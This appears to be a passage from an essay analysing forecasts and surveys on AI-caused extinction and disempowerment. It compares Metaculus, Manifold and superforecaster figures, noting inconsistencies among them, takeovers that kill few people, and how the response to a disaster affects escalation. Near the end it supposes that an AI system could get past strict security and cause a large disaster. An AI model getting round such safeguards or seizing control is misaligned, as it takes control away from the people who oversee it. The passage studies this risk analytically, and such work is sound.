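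The 2 percent is also hard to reconcile with the forecasts for the step from near-extinction to extinction. Dividing it by the 2.8 percent for a 95 percent loss through AI implies that about 70 percent of AI near-extinctions leave fewer than 5,000 people, compared with 22 percent for near-extinctions of any kind. AI being deadlier to survivors than other causes could explain little of this gap, because AI accounts for four fifths of the near-extinctions in the table. Even if every other near-extinction stopped short of extinction, the overall 22 percent would allow no more than 27 percent for AI.

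Deadlines don't explain the low forecasts for extinction either. Metaculus asked when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300. The 71 users who answered gave a median of 2046 and put three quarters of the probability before 2086. The superforecasters' medians from 2022 suggest a later date, with over nine tenths of the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 falling after 2050.

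Small groups and strong disagreement explain more. In January 2025, lbiii's Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1 percent and a mean of 19.1 percent. If the mean counted everyone equally, the more worried half must have averaged at least 37 percent. The median reveals almost nothing about that half's forecasts. The mean would be no better in the table, because it exceeds the 13 percent that the Ragnarök questions then gave for any AI catastrophe.

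The forecast for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) also moved a lot, from 7 percent in early 2025 to 2 percent that November, with 142 people forecasting. The later figure is within rounding of the 1 percent forecast for extinction by 2100.

Contradictions like these also appear in surveys. According to the same forum post, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment through a failure to control AI than to either outcome through AI in general, even though the general category includes failures of control.

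### Takeovers that kill few people

All the upper tiers on Metaculus and in the tournament count deaths or survivors, so the escalation chance leaves out takeovers that kill few people. In the example above, that excludes 60 of the 100 takeovers. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future in such a takeover, and the Ragnarök question about an AI catastrophe would still resolve as "no".

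Other forecasts suggest that this is a large omission. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports Metaculus estimates from early 2025 of the existential risk from general AI, which vary with when it arrives: 50 percent for an arrival between 2025 and 2030, 29 percent for the 2030s, 12 percent for 2040 to 2060, and 8 percent for the rest of the century. The median forecast for its arrival is now 2033, so the relevant figure is 29 percent, over ten times the forecast for a population below 5,000. Futures in which people survive but no longer hold power could account for much of the gap, although the two questions also drew different forecasters.

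The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI sceptics and worried experts together and similarly found that they disagreed less about AI when the questions covered the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in human well-being or population. So some of the sceptics' doubt is about whether AI will cause extinction, and whether it will do so this century, rather than about whether AI will turn out badly.

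### Smaller disasters that change what follows

The tiers also leave out what people do after a disaster, such as the safeguards governments might introduce. In October 2025, 34 Metaculus users gave an 80 percent chance that the response to an AI disaster that killed over a million people would be insufficient, up from 69 percent in December 2024.

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* is meant to measure how much the response to an AI catastrophe matters. Its prices imply that if such a catastrophe occurs before 2050, AI has a 66 percent chance of reducing humanity below 5,000 people if the response is insufficient, and a 4 percent chance if it is good enough. Hardly anyone has traded on it, and the gap would be misleading even in a busy market, because the death toll would affect whether judges called the response sufficient. Suppose that 50 of 100 AI catastrophes would leave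 fewer than 5,000 people whatever governments did. Judges would call the response insufficient in all 50, and perhaps in 25 of the others. The chance of falling below 5,000 would then be 67 percent after an insufficient response and zero after an adequate one, even though policy had made no difference.

Safeguards could also raise the escalation chance. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that strict security around AI models might prevent any notable incident until a system is capable enough to get past it, and that such a system could probably cause quite a large disaster. Fewer people would then die in small disasters, but takeovers would make up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes, and governments would have had less warning.
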